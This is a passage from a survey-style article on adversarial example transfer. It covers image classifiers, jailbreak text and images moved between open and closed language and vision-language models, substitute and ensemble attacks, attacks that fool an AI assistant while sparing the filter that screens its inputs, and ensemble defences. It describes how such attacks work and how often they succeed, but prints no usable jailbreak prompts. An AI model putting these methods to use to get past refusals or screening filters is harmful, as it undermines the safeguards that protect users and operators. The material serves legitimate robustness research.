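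Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) later found limits to this similarity in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, which applied four similarity measures to networks trained on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. On ordinary images, it rose consistently only for full ImageNet, and on the other two datasets only one of the four measures showed a significant trend.

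The networks' labels for ordinary images became less alike as robustness increased. This could be partly because robust networks make more errors, which gives them more opportunities to disagree. Klabunde and colleagues compared agreement with the maximum that the networks' accuracies allow, but unlike error consistency, this comparison does not correct for the agreement expected by chance.

Researchers traced much of the disagreement to the last layer, which turns internal features into class scores. When they replaced this layer in the robust ImageNet networks and trained the new one separately, most pairs of networks agreed more often than before, and more often than ordinary networks did. Agreement rose even though the new layers were less accurate, so the robust networks had similar features but had learned to use them differently.

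### Shared features or smoother losses

Springer and colleagues argue that slightly robust sources succeed because their features overlap with those of many other networks, whereas an ordinary network relies partly on features peculiar to it. A source with too much adversarial training no longer relies on non-robust features that ordinary targets still use, so its perturbations leave those features unchanged.

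To test this, the team perturbed each image until the source network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to an unrelated image. They then measured how similar the two images' activations were in the target network. For a ViT target, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.066 with an ordinary source to 0.206 with a training budget of 0.5, then fell to 0.086 with a budget of 5. For VGG-16, it rose from 0.333 to 0.528 at a budget of 0.1 and fell back to 0.333. Perturbations from slightly robust sources therefore changed many of the target's features in the intended way, as well as its label.

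The result also fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that a little adversarial training makes the source's loss smoother. An attack that overfits less to its source could transfer internal features better even if the source had learned no additional shared features. The decline at large budgets is also consistent with both explanations. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to worse gradient alignment, which one would also expect if the two networks used different features.

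*Defense That Attacks* shows that smoothness alone does not explain how well perturbations transfer from adversarially trained sources. A smoother source should help against both ordinary and robust targets, but switching from ordinary to adversarially trained sources lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by only 6.3 points and that of robust targets by 34.9. Although the perturbation budget was eight times the one used in their training, the robust targets still labelled 48.1% of images correctly when the perturbations came from ordinary sources, so the large budget alone does not explain their drop. They were vulnerable to the directions that robust sources find, which fits the idea that robust networks share features.

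The study offers weaker evidence for shared features. It used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. In its examples, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and the background. A few images are not enough to show that such differences cause transfer.

#### Small parts of larger patterns

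Attacks made on robust networks fool ordinary networks far more easily than attacks made on ordinary networks fool robust ones, and the feature explanation also has to account for this. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features are small parts of larger, robust patterns, such as a cat's whiskers within its face. An attack on a robust network has to change the larger pattern, which also changes the small parts that ordinary networks use, whereas an attack on an ordinary network can change only the small parts.

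Researchers trained networks as in the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, then tested them on images in which only an adversarially trained network's features predicted the class. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random labels were right 21.4% to 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With a fixed swap of labels, which is a stricter test, accuracy fell to between 11.1% and 14.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy on the stricter test was 21.8% to 24.4%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The networks' features overlap with those of the adversarially trained network, but this overlap explains only a small part of what they learned, especially on CIFAR-10.

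#### A limit of the similarity score

Hwang and colleagues' low score for five robust networks does not show that the networks have different weaknesses, although it seems to conflict with the idea that robust networks are alike. The five ResNet-18s, each trained with a different adversarial training method, averaged only 3.15 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a transfer rate of 23%. But robust models are hard to fool even with a white-box attack, and this limits the score. If such an attack succeeded only 40% of the time, a model could score no more than log 40 ≈ 3.7 even against itself.

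### Images stripped of texture

Another proposed difference between the families is their reliance on texture. Earlier studies found that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, while people and vision transformers rely more on shape. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by making large, visible changes to an image, of at least a set size, while keeping the source model's correct label. On CIFAR-10, the changed images soon had completely different texture statistics from the originals but kept some of their edges. Borji therefore predicted that a vision transformer would recognise images made on a convolutional network better than a second convolutional network would.

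Borji found the opposite when measuring retention, which is a model's accuracy on the changed images divided by its accuracy on the originals. For all but the smallest changes, the transformer's retention was 0.08 to 0.11 lower than that of the second convolutional network. This measure accounts for the transformer's lower original accuracy of 83.2%. However, the transformer was small and trained from scratch, so it may have relied less on shape than the larger transformers in earlier studies.

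Another possible explanation is that a convolutional network shares more cues with a second convolutional network than with a transformer. The attack preserves the cues the source model uses to recognise the class, so other models that use them may still label the image correctly. With the largest changes, a VGG-11 correctly labelled 48.5% of the images made on a ResNet-18, compared with 14.5% when the changes were random noise of the same size. In a pilot study, five people recognised only about 8% of the changed images, so the two networks seem to have used cues that people could not. The cues preserved from the transformer were less useful to other models, with an average retention of 0.15, compared with 0.41 for images made on the ResNet-18. The source's family does not explain all of this difference, because images made on the VGG-11 averaged only 0.21.

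## Transfer between language models and between vision-language models

A language model writes text instead of choosing a label from a fixed list, and its developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. An input that makes the model comply anyway is called a jailbreak, and some jailbreaks transfer between models. In 2023, researchers optimised jailbreak text on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the same text worked on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which companies offer only as a service.

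Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that an image optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model, which accepts images along with text, rarely jailbreaks another. By contrast, perturbed images transfer between classifiers, and jailbreaking text transfers between language models. The researchers tested more than 40 open models and optimised images against 30 of them, one at a time. Each image made its own model comply with many different harmful requests but had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same vision component or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

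Most vision-language models are adapter-based. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into a form the language model can use. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, studied a different design, Chameleon, which turns images and words into tokens in one shared sequence and is trained on both from the start. They optimised images and text on the smaller of two Chameleon models, then tried 80 harmful requests on the larger one and on LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based model. The table gives the share of requests that produced harmful answers.

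| | Larger Chameleon | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Optimised images | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Optimised text (three versions) | 2.5% to 6.3% | 7.5% to 41.3% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the images gained one request out of 80, while the best text gained 26. Text transfer was also unreliable, since one version did slightly worse than no attack. Some of the image results are weak evidence, because Rando and colleagues optimised the images using approximations of the step that turns them into tokens. With one approximation, images that worked for 70% of requests on the source model worked for none once the real step was restored. With the other, images still worked for 47.5% of requests on the source model, but these did not transfer either.

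### Two networks with the same function but different coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on the input can transfer because all models receive the input in the same form. In their explanation, an attack on a model's internal representation, meaning the numbers it computes from the input, transfers only if the other model arranges those numbers in a similar way.

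They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network computes H internal numbers, φ(x), and combines them with weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network stores the same information in different coordinates. Its internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, including perturbed ones.

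Suppose an attacker adds a vector δ directly to each network's internal numbers. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For example, the first network might compute the pair (3, 1) and output the first number, while the second stores the pair in reverse, as (1, 3), and outputs the second number, so both output 3. Adding (2, 0) to both pairs raises the first network's output to 5 but leaves the second's at 3.

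For a given length, δ has the greatest effect on the first network when it points in the direction of w. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is random, R is zero on average, because the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. Ignoring the sign, the average size of R is about √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 dimensions, as in several language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this is 0.0125, so the attack typically keeps little more than 1% of its strength. The probability that R is even as large as 0.1, in either direction, is less than 3 in a billion.

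The half of the proof about input attacks follows immediately from the assumption that the two networks compute the same function. Real networks don't compute the same function, and Mahmood and colleagues found transfer rates as low as 5% between some pairs of classifiers. The proof therefore shows why the two kinds of attack can differ, but not how often an input attack will succeed. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation.

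### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a source network assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class, and added it either to the pixels or to the activations of one layer. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the source, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations worked on the source but rarely on the others, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. Using up to seven source networks made no clear difference.

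The ten networks differed only in their random seed, so the experiment is not evidence about transfer between architectures. The budgets, which ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 in l∞ norm, also favoured the pixel attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is about eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the largest lets the attacker replace the whole image. The failure of the activation attack is not very surprising, since nothing makes networks with different starting weights put the same feature in the same channel.

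For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are vectors that enter the model directly and need not correspond to any words. They tested eight models in three groups, and the models within each group had the same number of internal dimensions. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on another. However, their success on the source model varied greatly between runs, which limits the conclusions one can draw from the failures to transfer.

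Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters on three datasets and saved it at intervals, which gave 13 versions. Many soft prompts worked as well on other versions as on the one they came from. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

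A second similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), separated the two groups less clearly. It was above 0.99 for the related versions and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. This fits the proof, because CKA depends on which inputs a model represents as similar to each other, and rotating all of the model's representations doesn't change that. Two models can therefore have a perfect CKA score without sharing the coordinates that a representation attack depends on.

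### Shared input is not enough for text to transfer

Gupta and colleagues tested input attacks by optimising text on pairs of vision-language models from a set of 16 and trying each text on the other 14. Even a single text's success rate ranged from 0 to 100% across those 14 models. Transfer seemed stronger to models built on the same language model as the sources, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference. The models received no images, so the test measured transfer between language models adapted for vision, some of them closely related. Text attacks can clearly transfer between such models, but a difference in input cannot explain the 0% results, because those models received the same text.

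Similarity between models is one possible explanation for transfer. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models. For each pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and how often both models placed the same ordinary prompts close together internally. Highly similar pairs never had weak transfer by the first measure, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer.

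The team then trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests. This made the models' representations more similar, and jailbreaks transferred better. Similarity therefore seems to be a cause of transfer, but imitation also changes a model's outputs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of representations.

The relationship may not extend to less closely related models. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared CKA with text transfer in three families of language models. The correlation was 0.91 within families but −0.34 between them, where more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. All three families are transformers, so neither study compares architectures as different as convolutional networks and vision transformers.

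These results make the distinction between input attacks and representation attacks less clear, but they do not contradict the proof, because both similarity measures ignore rotation. Transferring adversarial text may only require that two models agree on which inputs are similar, whereas transferring a representation attack also requires that their coordinates match.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that if models' representations converge as the models grow, as some researchers argue, one representation attack might work on many models. But the attack would still fail if the representations matched only up to a rotation. Convergence is also disputed. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear map aligns existing representations of images with those of language, and they expect this to persist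 at any scale. Their result compares images with language, though, so two vision-language models could still come to represent images alike.

### Why jailbreak images rarely transfer

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a vision-language model much like a representation attack, because it reaches the language model only through the projector. They compared how different models represented 100 photographs. Just after the projector, no two models had similar representations, but by the last layer, the representations had become very similar in models with the same underlying language model. When the researchers perturbed the representation just after the projector instead of the image, the attack transferred. They conclude that the projectors prevent ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring.

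Schaeffer and colleagues' results for near-copies of one model support this. They scored how much a model's answers helped with harmful requests. An optimised image raised the score to about 87.5% on its own model. On three models that started from identical weights but were trained on additional data, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The image also worked on later versions of the same model, though less well the longer training had continued. It had no effect on a model that started from the same weights but went through an extra first stage of training, which adjusted only the projector. Optimising an image on eight near-copies brought success close to the maximum on the other targets, but still had no effect on this one.

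However, all these models take pixels as input, just as they all take text, so the proof would predict perfect image transfer between two vision-language models that compute the same function. Image classifiers also convert pixels into their own representations, yet perturbed images often transfer between them. The explanation therefore depends on the measured differences between projectors, not on the proof. It does not cover Chameleon, which is not adapter-based. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Chameleon models also represent images differently from each other, but they did not test this.

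#### Too much freedom in the image

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. The number of possible 512 by 512 pixel images has about 1.9 million digits, while the number of possible texts in a typical attack has about a hundred. With so many options, an optimiser may find an image that exploits quirks of eight models as easily as one that exploits quirks of a single model. This would explain why attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. If so, restricting the image should improve transfer.

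Newer results support this prediction. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a restricted image on one open model. On one set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 58% of the time on average across four other open models. Without the restrictions, the rate was 30%, not much above the 25% for the accompanying text alone.

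The effect on closed models was smaller. Across GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average success rate was 32% with the attack and 20% without it. The team left out the most harmful requests. They also did not report how well the text alone worked on these models, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain came from the image. Image jailbreaks can therefore transfer in some cases, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues had left open. But Cui and colleagues' image is a conspicuous pattern, not a photograph with a small perturbation.

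### Changing what a model sees

Small perturbations do transfer to closed models when the aim is to change how a model describes an image. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used open image encoders as source models to perturb 1,000 images within an l∞ budget of 16/255. Each perturbation was designed to make models describe the image as if it were a different, chosen picture. An attack counted as successful if a language model judge rated the similarity between the descriptions of the perturbed image and the chosen picture at 0.5 or higher.

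The average success rate was 75.0% on six closed models and 66.7% on five newer ones tested in August 2026. Rates on the newer models ranged from 55.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judge probably passed few pairs by accident, because one older attack scored only 0.1% on the first six models with the same images.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three closed models described a perturbed photograph of a panda as a dog. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 described perturbed pictures of other things as chickens. One description was of a hen with a spider's web over it, so the perturbation had not completely hidden the original picture.

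These attacks make a model misdescribe an image without making it break its rules. A model that calls a panda a dog may still refuse every harmful request. The 75.0% success rate for descriptions and the near-zero rates for jailbreaks therefore measure different things and do not contradict each other. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), which also studies perturbations that change how models interpret images, calls direct comparison with jailbreak methods unfair for a similar reason.

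A plausible explanation for the difference in transfer is that training makes every projector pass on what is in a picture, in a form its own language model can use. If a perturbation gives a panda the features of a dog, and several vision encoders detect those features, each projector should convey "dog" even if its internal coordinates are unique. Ordinary training does not similarly make projectors convey "comply with this request" in response to a pattern of pixels, so an image that has this effect probably relies on peculiarities of one model. No experiment has yet tested this explanation with the same source models, targets and budget for both aims.

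*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) proposes that a jailbroken model still recognises a request as harmful but fails to refuse it because the image has shifted the model's internal state away from refusal. If so, a model could describe an image accurately and still be jailbroken by it.

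## Attacks that rely on transfer or on disagreement

The operator of a classifier can prevent white-box attacks by keeping its weights secret, and can limit each user's queries to hamper attacks that use the model's answers to refine an input. Neither measure stops a transfer attack. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) consider transfer attacks the most realistic of the three threats because a single submission may be enough. However, transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed, as *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out.

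### Substitute models

An attacker without a source model can train one on the target's answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) introduced this approach in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker does not know the target's architecture or training data and sees only its labels, not its scores. The attacker has the target label a small set of images and trains a substitute model on those labels. The attacker then concentrates further queries on directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, because labels there give the most information about the target's boundaries.

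The team tested this on a digit classifier they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that hid the finished model even from its customers. One substitute started from 150 MNIST test images and the other from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The substitutes labelled only 81% and 67% of test digits correctly. Yet the target mislabelled 84.24% and 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with them, compared with about 5% of ordinary digits. A poor classifier can therefore still be a useful source model for an attacker. Models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples made with logistic regressions, which are even simpler substitutes.

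When Papernot and colleagues attacked a target they had trained themselves, a substitute with the target's own architecture succeeded 75.74% of the time, while eight others ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%. These results suggest that the substitute's architecture matters, although Papernot and colleagues concluded that it has little effect on the attack.

Attackers often don't need to train a substitute, because they can download accurate models for similar tasks. *PubDef* (2023) therefore treats the attacker's options as a finite list of pairs, each consisting of a public source model and an attack method.

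### Why several dissimilar sources help

Liu and colleagues suspected that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another one. They tested this in 2016 with targeted attacks on five ImageNet networks. Examples computed on one network made another give the chosen wrong label at most 4% of the time. Examples computed on four networks together succeeded on the fifth 11% to 46% of the time. These perturbations were about a third larger, but enlarging the single-source perturbations had not helped. Untargeted examples from four sources fooled the fifth network 94% to 100% of the time, with smaller perturbations than the single-source attacks.

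They also submitted targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. They judged Clarifai's labels to be close to the target label for 2% of the examples made using a single network and 18% of those made using four.

The first-order condition for transfer helps to explain the gain. Suppose the gradients of any two models, including the target, have a cosine of c. If an attacker steps along the average of k source gradients, each rescaled to length one, the cosine between that step and the target's gradient is

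c / √[(1 + (k − 1)c) / k].

With c = 0.1, this is 0.10 for one source, 0.18 for four and 0.30 for 64. The parts of the gradients peculiar to each source mostly cancel, while the shared part adds up. Dissimilar sources work better because their gradients share less that the target's gradient lacks. If four sources had a cosine of 0.6 with each other but still only 0.1 with the target, the result would be 0.12.

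*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also recommends using more sources, and more diverse ones, based on a theory that does not assume the sources are independent. Part of its argument splits an adversarial example's average loss over a population of models into the loss of the average prediction and the variance of the predictions. More variance raises the average loss, but does not necessarily make more attacks succeed. Suppose the correct output is +1. If two models both output −1, the average squared loss is 4 and both are wrong. If one outputs −3 and the other +1, the average loss is 8, but only one is wrong.

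Adding source models keeps raising attack success, but each extra model helps less. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used up to 64 image classifiers as sources and found that each doubling of their number raised targeted success by about the same number of percentage points. The gains must shrink as success approaches 100%, and the pattern held only for attack methods that handle conflicts between the sources' gradients.

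The same team used 12 open image encoders to make perturbations with an l∞ budget of 16/255, then tested the perturbations on six commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Depending on the model and the object, 42% to 99% of the models' descriptions mentioned the object the attacker chose. Jia and colleagues showed in 2026 that newer commercial models are still vulnerable to this kind of attack.

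### The best source and the average source

An attacker can choose the source model, so a defender who tests only against typical sources may underestimate the danger. Fenaux and colleagues measured this with nine attacks and 181 models, some of which had defences such as adversarial training. Without an attack, the defended targets mislabelled 12.28% of CIFAR-10 images. The best attack from an undefended source raised this error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best from a defended source raised it by 17.19 points.

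Undefended targets showed the opposite pattern. On average across the nine attacks, they mislabelled 77.41% of images perturbed using undefended source models, but no more than 28.21% of those perturbed using defended ones. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much that knowledge helps. The table shows the targets' error rates for one attack on ImageNet.

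| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended source | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended source | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that the model is defended, the attacker uses a defended source and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender keeps the choice secret and uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker can expect an error rate of at most 36.07%. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. But the harm here is only 0.34 points, and it was at most 1.04 points across all 18 combinations of attack and dataset, much less than the effect of the attacker's choice of source.

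### How attempts add up

A modest success rate can become a serious risk if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt on an image succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 10%, this is 65% after 10 attempts, 88% after 20 and 99.5% after 50.

Attempts on the same image are usually not independent, because most attempts fail on an image far from the target's boundary. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time on one fifth of the images and never succeeds on the rest, so the average success rate is 10% per attempt. After 10 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on just under 20% of the images, and further attempts add almost nothing. If the attempts were independent, each with a 10% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on about 65% of the images after 10 attempts.

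The deepfake detectors of Mamede and colleagues show a similar effect. The stronger of two attacks succeeded 19.52% of the time on average. If attempts were independent, fewer than one image in 100,000 would withstand examples from all 59 sources, but 3.63% did, even with the second attack added.

Assuming independence usually overstates the risk, but it does not give a strict upper limit. If three source models each succeed on 20% of images, and on different images, together they could reach 60% instead of the 49% that independence predicts. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a test in which the attacker changed the weight given to each source model between queries, and targeted success rose from about 18% on the first query to 96% after 50.

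### Estimating the risk

Organisations increasingly have to document how well their models resist attack, for instance under the EU's AI Act. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, November 2025) proposes testing a model against attacks from at least three source models, chosen by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar models' internal representations are. At least one source should be similar to the target (a CKA score of about 0.55 or more) and at least one should be dissimilar (about 0.35 or less). The dissimilar sources are meant to reveal weaknesses that similar ones miss. A regression model then estimates the risk.

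The proposal has no experiments of its own. It relies on *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional networks under 14 attacks. The paper found no attack whose success was consistently related to similarity across all the networks. A regression tree predicted the success of some attacks with over 90% accuracy. However, average success rates for these attacks were between 92% and 94%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so guessing the average would have been nearly as accurate. The tree was less promising for PGD and the one-step attack, whose untargeted success rates varied far more.

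The high success rates are also surprising. Waseda and colleagues found that minimal perturbations hardly transfer, yet DeepFool, which stops just past the source model's boundary, transferred 92% of the time in this study. The study is weak support for using CKA to predict risk, especially for transformers, which it did not include.

Testing several sources can still give a lower limit on the risk. If one source fools the model on 30% of a representative set of images, an attacker with the same source, method and budget can expect to do about as well. But like any transfer test, this can't give an upper limit for all attackers, and Cox and Bunzel consider complete coverage infeasible. Statistics can give an upper limit only for a fixed combination of source, method and budget. For example, if an attack fails on all of 1,000 randomly chosen images, its true success rate is below about 0.3%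 with 95% confidence.

### Fooling one model and sparing another

An attacker may want an adversarial example not to transfer when one system screens another's inputs. Suppose a filter checks images before an AI assistant acts on them. If a perturbation changes how the assistant interprets an image but not how the filter does, the filter lets the image through as ordinary. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a different example, in which a car maker places objects by the road to confuse only a competitor's self-driving cars.

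In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) tested how precisely an attacker can choose which models to fool. They trained MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each of the 15 non-empty subsets of four networks, and each of 25 images of a 0, they looked for a perturbation that would make the networks in the subset classify the image as a 9 while the others still classified it as a 0. They succeeded in all 375 cases. In another test, they made each fooled network output a wrong label chosen at random for that network.

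The attacker had white-box access to every network, including those the attack was not meant to fool, which makes its success less surprising. A 784-pixel image can change in many directions, so an attacker who knows four networks' gradients can usually find a direction that lowers some margins and preserves others, unless the gradients are nearly parallel.

Khan and colleagues concluded that the networks might rely on very different features. However, their perturbations were smaller on average when the attack had to fool more of the four networks, which suggests otherwise. They suspected that this happened because their search had not found the smallest perturbations. Another possible explanation is that the networks were similar. Suppose two networks' margin gradients have length one and a cosine of 0.9. Lowering both margins by 1 takes a perturbation of length 1.03, but lowering one by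 1 and leaving the other unchanged takes 2.29. With a cosine of 0.2, the lengths would be 1.29 and 1.02, so fooling both would take the larger perturbation.

#### With less access to the spared model

Wang and colleagues extended selective attacks to different architectures and to attackers who know less about the models. Their main method raises the attacked model's loss while keeping the spared model's loss low. The table shows how often a spared VGG-16 made mistakes when they attacked a ResNet-50 whose weights they knew. The attack on the ResNet-50 succeeded more than 99% of the time in every row.

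| What the attacker has | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary attack that does not try to spare VGG-16 | 74.8% | 50.3% |
| VGG-16's weights | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| A retrained copy of VGG-16 | 5.8% | 26.3% |
| Two related networks, VGG-11 and VGG-19 | 20.0% | 32.9% |

Sparing a model is therefore much harder without its weights, particularly on ImageNet. The third row may overstate what an attacker without the weights could do. Wang and colleagues describe making the copy by resetting the final layer and retraining, so the copy probably started with most of the original's weights. The l∞ budget of 32/255 was also large, which gave the attacker more room to make the models disagree.

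With white-box access, the attacker can even fool the more robust of two models while the other still classifies the image correctly. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled adversarially trained networks more than 98% of the time, while ordinary networks of the same architecture misclassified at most 0.41% of the same images.

Wang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no access to either model's weights. They generated many perturbations on a third network, queried both models to see which of them each perturbation fooled, and trained a classifier to predict this from the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the resulting examples fooled the model under attack 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the class of the image, and the spared model 12% to 18% of the time. Selective attacks are possible with queries alone, but they are much less reliable, and the attacker must be able to query both the screening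 model and the one that acts.

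## Using several architectures to resist or detect attacks

If a perturbation can fool one model but not another, a defender can run several models on each input and combine their answers. How much protection this gives depends on how the defender combines the answers.

### Three ways to combine answers

A majority vote gives the label that most models output. A rejection rule, which Mahmood and colleagues call absolute consensus, gives a label only if all the models agree, and otherwise rejects the input. Random selection gives the label from one model, picked at random for each input.

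Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat until the first model labels it "dog". The table shows the system's output for each label the second model might give. The vote includes a third model, which still labels the photograph "cat".

| Second model's label | Majority vote of three | Rejection rule with two | Random choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat (unfooled) | cat | refused | wrong half the time |
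| dog (same mistake) | dog | dog | always wrong |
| frog (different mistake) | three-way tie | refused | always wrong |

Random selection can give a wrong label whether the fooled models make the same mistake or different ones. If only one of two models is fooled, the attack still succeeds half the time. A vote fails when enough models make the same mistake. Different mistakes also weaken it, because they take votes away from the correct class. With five models, two wrong votes for "dog" beat one vote each for "cat", "frog" and "ship". The rejection rule gives a wrong label only if every model makes the same mistake.

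The ordinary transfer rate can overstate how often attacks get past a defence that rejects inputs when its networks disagree, because it includes examples that make the networks give different wrong answers. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests by Waseda and colleagues, 14.7% of the examples that fooled a ResNet-18 also fooled a VGG-16, but only 9.3% made both networks give the same wrong answer. Those examples would succeed 57% of the time against a defence that picked one of the two networks at random, and 9.3% of the time against one that rejected disagreements. With only two classes, the transfer rate and the same-mistake rate are equal, because each input has only one possible wrong answer.

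A rejection rule also refuses ordinary inputs on which the models happen to disagree. Mahmood and colleagues avoided it for this reason, but the share of ordinary inputs refused varies a great deal. Their two CIFAR-10 models were 99.1% and 98.7% accurate, so they could disagree on at most 2.2% of the images. Their ImageNet models were both about 85% accurate and could disagree on up to 29%. The rule also makes it easy for an attacker to get an input refused, since fooling one model is enough.

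### One transformer and one convolutional network

Mahmood and colleagues paired a vision transformer, ViT-L-16, with a large convolutional Big Transfer (BiT) model and chose between them at random. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images labeled correctly before an attack that the system still labels correctly under attack.

Mahmood and colleagues call it naive to estimate the pair's robustness from the low transfer between the two families, because an attacker who knows both models has no reason to attack only one. On ImageNet, the momentum attack fooled the transformer every time, but only 26.3% of the resulting images fooled the BiT model. With a random choice between the two models, this attack would succeed (100 + 26.3)/2 = 63.15% of the time, which gives the naive estimate of 36.85% robust accuracy.

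Their own attack targets both models at once. At each step, it multiplies the transformer's loss gradient, pixel by pixel, by a map computed from the transformer's attention weights. It then takes a weighted sum of the result and the other model's loss gradient, and moves every pixel according to the sign of the sum. The attack succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet.

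*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* reports that the attack's success depends heavily on the weight given to each model. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the BiT model's accuracy to 0.1% but left the transformer's at 94.9%. With weights of 0.9998 for the transformer and 0.0002 for the BiT model, the accuracies were 27.3% and 24.7%. A likely reason is that the BiT model's gradient was far larger, so with equal weights it determined the sign for almost every pixel. A defender who tested only equal weights would have measured an average robust accuracy of 47.5% instead of 26.0%. For ImageNet, the supplement gives an average robust accuracy of 12.7%, which implies an attack success rate of 87.3%, while the main paper gives 91.8%. Either figure puts robust accuracy far below the naive forecast.

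Geometry helps explain why low transfer gave so little protection. If N models have flat boundaries at equal distances from an image, in mutually perpendicular directions, the shortest perturbation that crosses all of them is √N times as long as the shortest one that crosses a single boundary. For two models, that is only 41% longer. The CIFAR-10 limit of 0.031 per pixel leaves room for the extra length, because it allows an l2 length of up to 1.7, and Paiton and colleagues needed only 0.25 to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on most images.

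The experiment does not show how well a rejection rule would have worked, because Mahmood and colleagues did not report how often the two models gave the same wrong label. The models' separate accuracies imply only that the attack fooled both of them on at least 48% of the CIFAR-10 images and 75% of the ImageNet images. An attacker facing a rejection rule would try to make both models give the same wrong label. Khan and colleagues did this with up to four small MNIST networks at once.

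#### Attackers who do not have the weights

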